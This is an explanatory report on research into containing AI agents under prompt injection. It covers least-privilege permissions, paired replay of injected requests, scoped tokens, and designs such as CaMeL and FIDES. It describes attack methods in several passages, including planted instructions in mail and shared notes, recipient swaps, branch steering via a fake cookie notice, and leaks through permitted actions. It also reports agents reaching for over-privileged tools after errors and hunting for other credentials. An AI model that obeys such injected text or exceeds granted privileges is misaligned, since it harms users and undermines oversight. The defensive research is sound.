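Even with well-chosen permissions, an agent may have several ways to do a job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) reports a result from *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) that 6 of 11 models chose an over-privileged tool in more than 30% of cases across 544 scenarios. The meaning of that result depends on how Yang, Bu and colleagues ran the test.

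Each scenario offered three ordinary simulated tools and three with more power than the task required. Any of the six could complete the task. To change an employee's manager, for instance, an agent could use the normal personnel system or write directly to the employee database and bypass its checks. The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error. The researchers counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which newer models have since replaced.

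The 30% figure reflects how agents respond to errors more than how they choose tools when everything works. GPT-5.2 went straight to a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but it switched to one in 13 scenarios after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. The agent in Anthropic's case showed the same overeager behaviour when it met a login error and went looking for other credentials.

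General safety training did not reliably reduce over-privileged choices. When one Qwen model was trained to refuse harmful requests, its score for harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed at privilege itself worked better, lowering Qwen3-8B's rate to 27.0%. Yang and colleagues left the hardest choices out of the test by discarding scenarios in which reviewers could not clearly tell which tool had more privilege.

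### Giving privilege a price

Parkinson and colleagues propose a scheme called elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small baseline of permissions and can temporarily gain more within limits its owner has set. Each extra permission expires after a fixed time and draws on a budget that slowly refills. While planning, the agent can see how much of the budget each permission would use, so it can choose a tool that uses less or return a permission early.

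In the paper's example, a session is charged 1 unit a minute for holding permission to read, 3 for permission to write, and 9 for permission to administer. The software that issues credentials multiplies the charge by 1/(1 − φ), where φ is the share of a forbidden combination already present in the session. One such combination is Willison's lethal trifecta, broadened so that the power to change something counts the same as a way to send data out. The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three parts is present and 3 when two are. The software never grants the third. It also keeps a record that a session has touched private data after the permission to read that data has expired, because the agent may still have the data in its context.

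The researchers do not rely on prices for security, because they accept that a hijacked agent has no reason to save its budget. The issuer enforces the budget, the expiry times and the forbidden combinations whatever the agent does. In a simulation, a hijacked coding agent requested access to one private code repository a minute. It obtained access to eight, for 11 to 18 minutes each, before its remaining budget was too small for another. The issuer refused the permission it needed to publish them. The researchers chose the numbers to illustrate the design, and they note that a budget limits how long data is exposed, but copying the data may take seconds.

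Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) tested whether privilege labels influence agents that nobody has hijacked. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, they ran Yang's 544 scenarios on eight models and added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 8/10". For Qwen3.5-397B, the rate of over-privileged choices under Yang's definition fell from 38.4% to 19.1%, but the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell only from 77.2% to 73.0%. The model often tried each ordinary tool once and then used the powerful one, although a second attempt at any ordinary tool would have succeeded.

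Combining the labels with an instruction to prefer minimal permissions and retry failed tools reduced that share to 39.3%. The share of tasks the model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. This is a large improvement for a few lines of text, but the model still used unnecessary power in about two out of five scenarios. In a smaller trial with two other models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers randomized 30% of the label values. Labels can therefore help even when some are wrong, but models may also follow false labels, so an attacker who can edit a tool's description might make a dangerous tool look safe.

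## Paired replay: testing whether narrow permissions contain a hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker plants instructions in Nora's mail and nothing bad happens. Her assistant may have ignored them, or it may have obeyed but lacked the permission to carry them out. Many tests of agents report a single attack success rate, which doesn't distinguish these cases. The difference matters for blast radius because only the missing permission would still protect Nora if the assistant obeyed. Hagverdiyev (2026) measured the two separately in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*.

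### Defining compromise and consequence

For each task *t*, a researcher writes down *I*ₜ, the set of actions the task permits and the resources it permits them on. If the user wants a summary of report.txt, the set contains only reading report.txt. The model then makes a request *q*, which names an action, a resource and any details, such as an amount to pay. Two quantities describe what follows:

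- *C* = 1 if *q* is not in *I*ₜ, and 0 if it is.
- *H* = *C* × *Y*, where *Y* = 1 if the service executes *q*, and 0 if it doesn't.

*C* records compromise, and *H* records its consequence, which Hagverdiyev calls harmful execution. In one run, a document contained an instruction to delete report.txt. Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, generated a request to delete the file and gave the reason as "Follow system instruction to delete report.txt", so *C* was 1. The service deleted the file when the token was broad (*H* = 1) and rejected the request when the token was narrow (*H* = 0).

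### One request under four conditions

The usual way to compare two permission systems is to run the agent under each and count the successful attacks. But a language model's output is partly random. Given the same task twice, it may request to delete a file in one run and only to read it in the other. If the deletion request occurs only in the run with the broad token, the narrow token will seem to have prevented a deletion that the model never requested in the narrow-token run. Many runs average out this luck, but they still measure the model and the permissions together and don't show what each system would have done with the same bad request.

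In paired replay, the model fetches the document containing the attacker's text and then makes one request. The test software freezes that request and submits it under four conditions, restoring the files and accounts to the same state each time. If the service refuses, the model sees the refusal and gets one more decision. The model makes each of these follow-up decisions separately, so they are not paired.

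The first condition used a broad bearer token, which was genuine and unexpired but did not limit actions or resources. The second used a scoped token, which listed the actions and resources in *I*ₜ. The other two added a further mechanism to the same scope.

One of these was DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), which Fett, Campbell and colleagues specify in *RFC 9449*. A bearer token normally works for anyone who holds it. DPoP makes the token sender-constrained by tying it to a private key held by the program that requested the token. For each request, the program signs a small proof that covers the request's method and web address, the time, a unique identifier and a fingerprint of the token. A thief who has the token but not the key cannot produce this proof.

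DPoP does little against a hijacked agent, because the agent's program holds the key and signs the bad request like any other. Fett and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with malicious code in a web page, which can use the page's key without stealing it. DPoP's signature also doesn't cover the body of the request, which usually contains details such as the amount of a payment or the text of an email.

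In the last condition, the service left the decision to Open Policy Agent (OPA), a separate program that applies written rules. The service sent OPA the request and the token's contents, and refused the request if no valid answer came back. Such a program can keep the rules for many services in one place, but here OPA applied the same scope as the token.

### What the models requested and what the services executed

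Hagverdiyev wrote 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. The attacker tried to destroy or disclose something, cause an outside effect, or gain authority. Five small models running on a local computer each attempted every scenario ten times, which produced 6,374 valid decisions made after the model had read the attacker's text.

| Model | Requests outside the task | Executed with the broad token | Executed, as a share of valid decisions | Safe next step after a refusal (scoped token) |
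|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 636 | 454 | 35.5% | 94% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 522 | 484 | 37.8% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 629 | 465 | 36.7% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B | 154 | 133 | 10.4% | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B | 113 | 113 | 8.9% | 100% |

In total, the models made 2,054 requests outside their tasks. The services executed 1,649 of them with the broad token and none under the three scoped conditions. The other 405 failed even with the broad token, so their failure can't be attributed to the narrow permissions. In one of these, an attacker wanted Llama 3.1 to share a calendar called "project", but the model tried to list "project-1", which the service could not find. *C* was still 1, so *C* also counts plain mistakes.

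Llama 3.2 also twice took an action outside its task with no attacker's text in its input. Two cases are too few to show how common this is. A permission check would block such an action, as it would an attacker's, provided that the action is not on the list of permitted ones. The check compares each request with that list, whatever the reason for the request.

After a refusal, the models usually took a safe next step, meaning they either made a successful permitted request or stopped using tools. None of their follow-up requests caused harmful execution. Gemma stopped using tools after trying to delete report.txt, which counts as safe, but Hagverdiyev did not check whether the user ever got the summary.

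Pairing the requests had little effect on the average error. Hagverdiyev used the recorded decisions to simulate thousands of evaluations that drew a fresh request for each condition, and their average error was within 0.02 percentage points of the error with paired requests. When the narrow token always scores zero, the difference between the tokens' scores is the broad token's score, and pairing cannot make that score more precise. Pairing does show, for each refused request, whether the broad token would have allowed it.

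To try another environment, Hagverdiyev used six banking and calendar tasks from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated accounts for testing agents. With Llama 3.2, attacks succeeded in 11 of 24 runs with a broad token and 0 of 24 with a scoped one. The model completed the user's task in only 5 of the broad runs and 6 of the scoped ones, and in only 9 of 24 runs without an attack. It encountered the attacker's text in 15 of the broad runs and 17 of the scoped ones, so less exposure does not explain why no attacks succeeded with the scoped token. The extension adds little to the main result because it used only six hand-picked tasks, and the model never reached the attack in one of them.

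### Why the result had to be close to zero

The scoped token allows only requests in *I*ₜ, while *H* counts only requests outside it. No request can satisfy both conditions, so *H* is always zero if the software works as designed. Hagverdiyev calls the zero "expected" and presents the method of measurement as the contribution.

The experiment does show that the software enforced the list correctly on these requests. It also shows how often the models would have done damage without it, but that result is dated. The models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and current commercial models follow injected instructions far less often. Hagverdiyev also tried OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, which made no out-of-scope requests in 253 and 234 valid decisions, respectively, so the narrow permissions had nothing to block. An easily hijacked model is more useful for testing permissions,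 because the service's check does not depend on which model sent the request.

The list itself is a bigger assumption. Researchers wrote *I*ₜ for every scenario, which was easy because the tasks named the file or calendar. No service refused any of the 2,463 permitted requests, but that also follows from the design. A request like "Pay the invoices that came in this week" doesn't specify which payees to list, and even an expert may have trouble finding the smallest permission for a task, as Microsoft Graph shows. If the list is too wide, the extra actions it permits never count towards *H*.

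### How much zero failures can show

Even without the circular definition, zero failures would not prove the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the 95% upper bound, which is about 3/*n*. With 128 scenarios, the bound is about 2.3%.

Using the 2,054 out-of-scope requests as *n* would lower the upper bound to 0.15%, but repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, as with the tests of auto mode. *ClawsBench* (2026), a benchmark for office agents, reports a correlation of 0.48 between repeated trials of one task and therefore treats the task as the unit. The choice of unit can change the bound considerably. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) reports no losses when researchers reran coding agents' work under a restrictive policy, with an upper bound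 of 4.95% when each piece of work is counted separately and 11.29% when only the 25 tasks are counted.

Even 128 may overstate the number of independent scenarios. Hagverdiyev built them as eight variations on each of 16 combinations of domain and goal. If a flaw would affect a whole combination, such as every attempt to disclose mail, *n* is closer to 16 and the exact bound is about 17%. Scenarios in which no model left its task did not test the permissions.

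These bounds can also mislead in the other direction. A permission check is ordinary software, so it fails when a request takes a form the programmer overlooked, not at random in 2.3% of cases. Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, collected 33 variants of harmful requests, including file paths that climb out of a permitted folder and web addresses that resemble permitted ones. A simple check of the details would have admitted 18 of them, and a more careful one 6. A check tied to the user's task, which also tracked confidential data, would have admitted 1. Trying to break the check in this way gives better evidence of its strength than more runs of simple attacks.

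### Telling the model or removing the tool

A developer can also state the permissions in the agent's instructions without changing any service. *Prompts Don't Protect* (Uppala, 2026) compared this with hiding the forbidden tools. The experiment used a catalogue of 507 tools and the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for agents to find and call tools. Each of 200 tasks tempted an agent to use a tool outside its role. In one, a message to an analytics agent began "I'm the CFO" and demanded an urgent $5,000 refund.

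Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose an unauthorized tool in 48.5–68.5% of tasks when they could see all the tools and had no guidance. With a list of permitted tools in their instructions, the rate fell to 4.0% for Llama, 11.5% for Haiku and 37.0% for Qwen. When a proxy, a program between the agent and the tools, removed the unauthorized tools from the catalogue, the rate was 0%.

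The fair comparison is between 4–37% and 0%. The 48–68% in Uppala's abstract comes from a condition in which the models had not been told to avoid forbidden tools, although the abstract says they had. Uppala also forced the models to call a tool every time, so they could not decline. In a separate test, the models were free to decline 100 requests that their permitted tools could not satisfy. With only the written list, Haiku made no tool call in 99% of cases, while Qwen still called a tool in 65%. Written permissions may therefore work fairly well for one model and badly for another.

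The design again guarantees the 0%, since a model can't select a tool missing from its list. If it invents the tool's name, a second check blocks the call. In Hagverdiyev's terms, hiding tools reduces *C*, whereas a scoped token reduces *H* but not *C*. Compared with the written list, hiding tools raised success on authorized tasks from 77.9% to 82.1% for Llama but lowered it from 60.7% to 48.6% for Qwen.

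A tool filter is also coarser than Hagverdiyev's scoped tokens. In one attack, a model with permission to read inventory.csv was told to read payroll.csv instead. The scoped token blocked the request because it specified which file the model could read. A filter that only hides tools would have let the request through, because the agent needs the file-reading tool for its real task. Similarly, in *NetInjectBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, blocking the tool that changes network settings did not reduce unsafe actions in attacks aimed at sensitive information. The rate stayed at 100%.

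### Harm done with permitted actions

Aljumaily and colleagues avoided the circularity by judging each action's effect with a separate program that does not use the permissions. They ran 13 tasks on two small Qwen models and tested each defence against 156 attacks per model. With no defence, 66% of attacks succeeded on the smaller model and 86% on the larger. With a list of permitted tools, the kind of control that scored 0% in Uppala's test, 42% and 67% still succeeded. Checks on the details of each call reduced the rates to 9–10% and 21–22%, and permissions tied to the task reduced them to 1.3% and 7.7%.

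All the attacks that got past the task-bound permissions came from one task, in which the agent had to write a report on pressure readings. The attacker wanted a false report, and the agent had permission to write the report. Against the larger model, 7.7% of the 156 attacks succeeded. That is 12 attacks, the number run on each task, so the model wrote the false report every time. A low average success rate can therefore include a task that the permissions don't protect at all.

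Static permissions also fail to limit how often an agent does something. In an early trial by Hagverdiyev, an agent made the same legitimate payment twice. Both payments were within its scope, so *H* was zero even though the user paid twice.

Data can also leak through a permitted action. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) had a coding agent send status reports to an approved service. An attacker wrote text telling it to include a secret from a configuration file. Blocking all network access stopped every leak, but in the larger of their two experiments it also stopped the 12 of 24 ordinary tasks that had to send something. When separate software forwarded requests to the approved service, all 24 tasks worked again, but secrets leaked in 4 of 36 attacks. The user had authorized sending reports to that service, so by Hagverdiyev's definitions, with the service as the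 resource, *C* and *H* would both be zero for these leaks.

The same would be true if Nora let her assistant write to one client and a hijacker made it attach another client's unpublished contract. This harm is part of the residual blast radius, but a count of blocked requests doesn't include it. When Debenedetti and colleagues had a model choose its tools before it read any untrusted text, the success rate of attacks on GPT-4o fell to 7.5%. But in 17% of their test cases, the tools needed for the user's task were also enough to carry out the attack.

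Checking the contents of messages can reduce the leaks that remain. When Singh and Srinivasa blocked any message that contained a complete line from the file of secrets, leaks fell from 4 to 2. Both remaining leaks came from an attack that copied the secret's value without its label. Lee and Lee (2026) found a similar gap in *Subjects, Not Authors*, where software removed protected fields from a record before a model received it. The software kept the named fields from the model in all 105 cases, whereas a written instruction to protect them failed in all 105. But when sensitive values appeared outside the named fields, the model received them in all 7 cases.

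The strictest rule that Singh and Srinivasa tested allowed only a fixed public status message. It stopped both attacks but rejected both legitimate reports, because the agent had typed a line break in a different notation. Once the rule accepted the usual variants, the legitimate reports went through and the attacks still failed, though each was run only twice. This kind of rule works when someone can write the acceptable message in advance, which Nora can't do for her letters to clients.

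## CaMeL: keeping untrusted text away from decisions and private data

A permission check that lets Nora's assistant write to a client would also let it attach another client's contract. To tell these cases apart, software has to track where the attachment came from and who may see it. CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025), records both for every value an agent handles. It also prevents the model that plans the agent's actions from reading anything a stranger could have written.

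### Two models and a controller

An ordinary agent gives one model both the user's request and the text of other people's messages. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, while a quarantined model with no tools reads emails, web pages and other untrusted text. An ordinary program, called the controller, passes data between them.

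If Nora asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a name such as `$VAR1` and returns only the name to the privileged model. The privileged model then sends a command to summarize `$VAR1`, the quarantined model writes the summary, and the controller stores it as `$VAR2` and shows it to Nora. An instruction hidden in the email can corrupt the summary, but the instruction never reaches the privileged model, which has the tools. Willison's one exception is that the controller may pass the quarantined model's answer to the privileged model if the answer is one of a fixed set of categories, which the controller can check.

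Willison called his solution "pretty bad" because it would make assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use. Debenedetti and colleagues found a further problem, which Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. The quarantined model can't use tools, but the agent passes its answers to tools. If the agent takes the recipient's email address from a document, anyone who can edit the document can choose where the email goes.

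### One request as a program

Suppose Marta, who manages projects at the translation agency, keeps meeting notes that every attendee can edit. Nora tells her assistant, "Send Marta the document she asked for at our last meeting. Her address and the document's name are in the notes." The CaMeL paper uses a similar request.

CaMeL's privileged model sees only this request and the tool descriptions. It writes the whole plan as a program, in a restricted form of the programming language Python, before any model reads the notes. A simplified version might be:

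```
notes    = read_notes("last meeting")
title    = ask_quarantined("Which document did Marta ask for?", notes, answer=Text)
address  = ask_quarantined("What is Marta's address?", notes, answer=EmailAddress)
document = fetch_file(title)
send_email(to=address, body="Here is the document.", attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It tags every value with its sources and the people allowed to read it.

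| Value | Where it came from | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| notes | The shared notes file | Everyone at the meeting |
| title and address | The notes, through the quarantined model | Everyone at the meeting |
| document | Nora's folder for the agency, chosen by a title from the notes | Nora and the agency's staff |
| body | The program | Anyone |

A value computed from several others inherits all their sources, and only people allowed to read every input may read the result. This technique, called information-flow tracking, is decades older than language models.

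The interpreter also checks a policy before each tool call. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe these policies as Python functions that receive the requested call, its details and their tags, and return "allow" or "deny" with a reason. A policy for Nora's email might be:

```
before send_email(to, body, attachment):
    allow if the user typed "to" or has it in her contacts,
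          and "to" may read both the body and the attachment
    otherwise ask the user
```

Marta is in Nora's contacts and works for the agency, so the email goes out without a question.

### An added step and a changed recipient

Suppose someone adds a line to the notes telling the assistant to also email Nora's tax returns to an outside address. In an ordinary agent, this line would enter the document the model uses to choose its next action. In CaMeL, only the quarantined model reads the line, and the program takes only a title and an address from that model. An attacker who controls the model's answers can therefore only supply a wrong title or address. The program is fixed and sends one email whatever the notes contain, so it stops this attack without any policy.

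A subtler attacker changes Marta's address in the notes. The quarantined model reports the new address, and the program runs as written because the attack adds no step. Since the new address isn't in Nora's contacts, the policy makes the interpreter ask her before sending. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which describes agents in a formal programming language, analyzes a similar attack on a CaMeL-style program. The injection could not change the email's subject or body, and the recipient's address stayed marked as untrusted because it came from an untrusted email.

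The attacker could also leave the address alone and change the title to that of another client's contract. The program would fetch the contract, but Marta is not allowed to read it, so the policy would catch this too. If the attacker names a different document in the agency's own folder, Marta gets the wrong file, and neither the program nor the policy prevents it.

### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) divides CaMeL's guarantee into two parts. The first, control-flow integrity, means the agent's tool calls follow a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. If the plan contains a choice, such as "if the notes mention a deadline, add it to the calendar", untrusted text can determine which branch runs, but it can't add one. The second part is that the interpreter enforces the chosen policies on every tool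 call, so a system with no policies has only control-flow integrity.

Each request therefore has its own blast radius. A hijacker can use only the tool calls in the program, with any details that the policies accept. For Nora's request, that means one file and one email, even if the assistant also has permission to make payments. The privileged model sets the permitted actions when it writes the program, whereas in the paired-replay experiment a researcher had to list them for every task.

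The guarantee holds even if an attacker fully controls the quarantined model, but only if the request really comes from the user, the tool descriptions are honest, the tags are accurate, and the interpreter works correctly. The policies must also forbid what the user would forbid, and the user must decide well when a policy leaves the decision to her.

The guarantee does not ensure that the privileged model writes a good program. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) point out in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trusted. If the privileged model added a line to delete the notes afterwards as cleanup, CaMeL would run it unless a policy forbade it. The design therefore limits hijacked agents much more tightly than overeager ones.

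Because the program is written before any of it runs, a person or another program can inspect it first. CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL by Nikolaou and colleagues, maps every path the program could take and checks each one against rules about the order of actions. One rule is that a security team's agent must get approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL's own policies check one call at a time, so they would detect a missing approval only when the agent reached that step. CaMeLoT simplifies loops when it maps the program, so it can reject some safe programs.

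### Results on AgentDojo

The standard test for designs like CaMeL is AgentDojo, the set of simulated accounts that supplied six tasks for the scoped-token experiment. It has 97 user tasks in four settings (an office workspace, Slack, a bank and travel booking) and 35 attacker goals. Pairing each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting gives 949 attacked tasks. The attacker's text is in data that the agent reads while doing the user's task, and code checks whether the user's goal and the attacker's goal were each met.

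*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compares CaMeL's published results for the model GPT-4o with new measurements of the same model undefended. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests CaMeL on 15 open models, 13 of them with at most 12 billion parameters. Usage is measured in text tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, which are unrelated to access tokens.

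| Agent | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded | Text tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, undefended | 83.0% | 57.7% | Baseline |
| GPT-4o with CaMeL | 53.6% | 0% | 2.82 times the input, 2.73 times the output |
| 15 open models, undefended | 59.4% | 16.7% | 28,000 per run |
| 15 open models with CaMeL | 24.9% | 0.14% | 93,700 per run |

The 0.14% is 20 successes in 13,935 attempts, and 17 of those successes were on a single model with 2.6 billion parameters. *SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a competing design, reports similar results from an adapted version of CaMeL, which completed 29 of the 97 tasks and withstood all 629 attacks in that test. When GPT-4o was under attack, CaMeL completed 54.5% of tasks, compared with 50.0% for the undefended agent, which the injections often diverted from its work.

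Many of the tasks that fail under CaMeL fail for reasons unrelated to security. The privileged model has to write code that unpacks a tool's output before it has seen any, so a missing detail in the tool's description can break the program. In Xu and colleagues' test, more than 15% of runs ended without a working program for 8 of the 15 models, and for one model 68% did. Better models lose fewer tasks. On a different benchmark, made up of multi-step professional tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowered success by 21.6 percentage points on average over five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

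The zeros in the table are weaker evidence than they appear. In the same study, GPT-5.5 with no defence except its own training also withstood all 949 attacks in a version of AgentDojo that splits the work among several agents. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reached 0% with GPT-4o by having a model delete suspicious instructions from each tool's output, and the agent still completed 74.1% of its tasks. They conclude that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak. An attacker who studies such a filter may well get past it, and PromptArmor's newer attacks still sometimes succeed against the latest models. The argument for CaMeL is that its design prevents attackers from adding steps, however they word their instructions.

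### Who writes the policies, and who answers the questions

The recipient swap shows how much depends on the policies, and the CaMeL paper lists the need for someone to write them among its limitations. Willison has worked on application security for two decades and still finds Amazon's cloud permission system confusing, so he is nervous about any design that asks ordinary users to think about policies. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect organizations with hundreds of connected services to accumulate duplicated and inconsistent rules, and they recommend keeping the rules in one shared system such as Open Policy Agent. Nora would depend on the defaults her assistant's developer chose.

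Peters-Gill and colleagues also avoided the problem by running all their CaMeL agents without policies, because any choice of policies would have been arbitrary and would have affected the results. This is reasonable for their purpose, but tasks that a policy would have interrupted ran uninterrupted, so the success rates may be higher than they would be with policies in force.

A policy also can't distinguish a new client's address from an attacker's, because both are unfamiliar and come from untrusted text. Nora has to decide, and she may approve out of habit, as users of Claude Code often seem to. CaMeL's approval prompt can at least be more informative than most agents' prompts, since the interpreter has a record that the address came from notes other people can edit.

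Tallam and Miller suggest reducing the number of questions by sorting actions into three levels of risk. Reading non-sensitive data would need only a basic check. Changes within the user's own account would need a quick confirmation if they involve untrusted data. Emails, payments and irreversible actions would need full checks and stronger approval. This would suit someone who mostly reorganizes files, but Nora's assistant mostly writes to clients, so many of its tasks would be in the strictest level.

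### FIDES: plans that depend on what the agent reads

CaMeL can handle "pay the invoices that came in this week", because the program can loop over the messages and extract an amount and a payee from each. It can't handle "do whatever Marta's email asks", because nobody can write the steps before reading the email. Costa and colleagues at Microsoft call such tasks data-dependent. They classify 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks this way, including 9 of the 21 in Slack but only 2 of the 40 in the office workspace.

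Their own system, FIDES, plans one step at a time. After each tool call, it compares the tags on the result with those on the text the planning model has already seen. FIDES passes trusted parts of the result directly to the planning model and replaces untrusted parts with variable names. For an email, the planning model might see the date but not the text.

Suppose Nora asks FIDES to check her last three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to her calendar. The planning model has a quarantined model read the hidden emails and answer only yes or no. If the planning model sees a yes, it has the quarantined model extract the details and passes them to the calendar without seeing them. A yes or no is one bit of information, which is too little to contain an instruction. The planning model can also read an email in full, but everything it does afterwards counts as influenced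 by untrusted text.

FIDES can enforce two general policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if no untrusted text influenced it. The second allows data to be sent only to people who have permission to read it. This doesn't stop a hijacking by itself, but it limits the damage, because even a hijacked agent can't send the data to anyone else.

With GPT-4o and no defence, 152 of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded. With FIDES but no policies, 21 succeeded. With policies, none did, excluding three that AgentDojo's automatic checks counted as successes but Costa and colleagues judged harmless on inspection. When there was no attack, FIDES with policies completed about 52% of tasks, compared with 82% for the undefended agent, with results weighted by the number of tasks in each setting. CaMeL reduced completion by almost the same amount. A stronger reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, raised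 completion on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%.

FIDES's zero depends on unusually good labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, so FIDES had a complete list of the places where an attack could appear. A real mail service has no such list, so it would have to either distrust more data and complete fewer tasks, or risk missing a place where an attack could appear. They also left the restricted yes-or-no answers out of this test because few AgentDojo tasks needed them.

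### False content in a valid plan

Neither CaMeL nor FIDES checks whether what the agent reads is true. An email can make the quarantined model return an empty summary or the wrong meeting time, and the plan continues with the false value. A summary can also pass an attacker's instruction to a human. Tallam and Miller give the example of a document containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. If the summary includes that instruction, Nora may follow it herself. Tallam and Miller suggest having another model scan the output, which brings back the filters that CaMeL was meant to make unnecessary.

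False content is a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL to these agents. The privileged model can't see the screen, so it has to plan for everything that might appear there, such as a login page or a cookie notice. A quarantined model looks at the screen and reports what is there, and the interpreter follows the matching branch of the plan. Plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo.

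This preserved up to 57% of the performance of a leading model and used 1.88 times as many text tokens. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many, because it consults the planning model again at every step. The 57% is generous because it counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeded. Of 109 tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could do undefended, the CaMeL version solved 62 by that measure, but only 31 on the first attempt.

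Because the plan has so many branches, an attacker can do a lot using only the existing ones, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. They put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. When the plan reached its routine step for closing cookie notices, the agent clicked the fake one and landed on the attacker's website. Comparing the screenshot with the page's code blocked the attack on one type of advertisement but not on another. A policy would be hard to write because the same click can close a notice on one page and confirm a payment on another.

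### Side channels

Data can also leak through the pattern of an agent's actions. Suppose Nora's program looks up an exchange rate on a public website once for each unpaid foreign invoice. The requests contain no private data, so every policy allows them, but the website's operator can count them and learn how many invoices she hasn't paid. Tallam and Miller describe similar leaks through errors that occur only when a secret has a certain value, and through the time a step takes. They propose limiting loops like Nora's, or asking the user before one of them changes anything.

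FIDES has the same gap by design. Its formal guarantee, explicit secrecy, covers the direct copying of private data but not what an observer can infer from the order of tool calls. A stronger guarantee, non-interference, would cover both, but Costa and colleagues explain that enforcing it would mean blocking almost any outwardly visible action after the agent had read something private. Leaks through inference are slow, often one bit at a time, so they would be impractical for stealing eleven years of mail. They matter more when the secret is a single bit, such as whether her sister's test was positive.

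### When the request contains someone else's words

CaMeL trusts the user's request completely, so its checks against added steps don't cover text that gets into the request. Its fixed program would not have protected the employee who pasted a stranger's prompt into Claude Code, although a policy on credentials could still have helped.

The same thing can happen without any mistake by the user when agents pass work to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a coworker a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent read the database, a second sent messages, and a third coordinated the other two. An instruction planted in the database ended up in the summary, which the coordinator included in its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted, so its privileged model wrote a program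 that also emailed the applicants' data to an outsider. The system leaked the data even though CaMeL's guarantee held for each agent.

The researchers fixed this by giving agents two channels, one for instructions and one for data, and by changing the interpreter to reject any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In their version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 0.2% of the time when each agent had its own CaMeL and never with the two channels. On the benchmark of professional tasks, the change lowered the agents' success rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than a point for the two strongest models.

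Long conversations create a similar vulnerability. When a conversation grows too long for a model to process, many agent programs replace the older part with a model-written summary. In *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,108 such replacements in Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and each time the program inserted the summary as if the user had written it.

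Fei and colleagues tested how this affects Progent, a defence in which a model reads the user's request and writes the list of permitted actions. In one test, the user had already named the account for the rent, and a forged notice gave a different one. When Progent derived its permissions from the summary, they allowed payment to the forged account in 91% of cases with one model and 59% with another. When it used only the user's own words, the permissions never allowed that payment. The test did not include CaMeL, but a privileged model that planned from such a summary would have the same weakness. The researchers' remedy is to authenticate each of the user's messages on arrival and give only those messages to the component that sets permissions.

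### Fixed rules in place of model-written ones

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) groups CaMeL, FIDES and Progent together because each enforces security outside the model. When CaMeL's model writes a bad program, the user's task usually fails, but a bad list of permissions from Progent's model may let an attack succeed. In Xu and colleagues' test on 15 open models, 676 attacks succeeded against Progent and 20 against CaMeL.

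*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes SEAgent, a system that keeps its rules entirely outside the model. It uses mandatory access control, which applies fixed rules to every program regardless of what the program requests. Someone labels each agent, tool and database in advance, and SEAgent records how information moves between them. The rules then allow particular paths, block them or require confirmation. One such path might run from an untrusted source to a tool that opens the front door.

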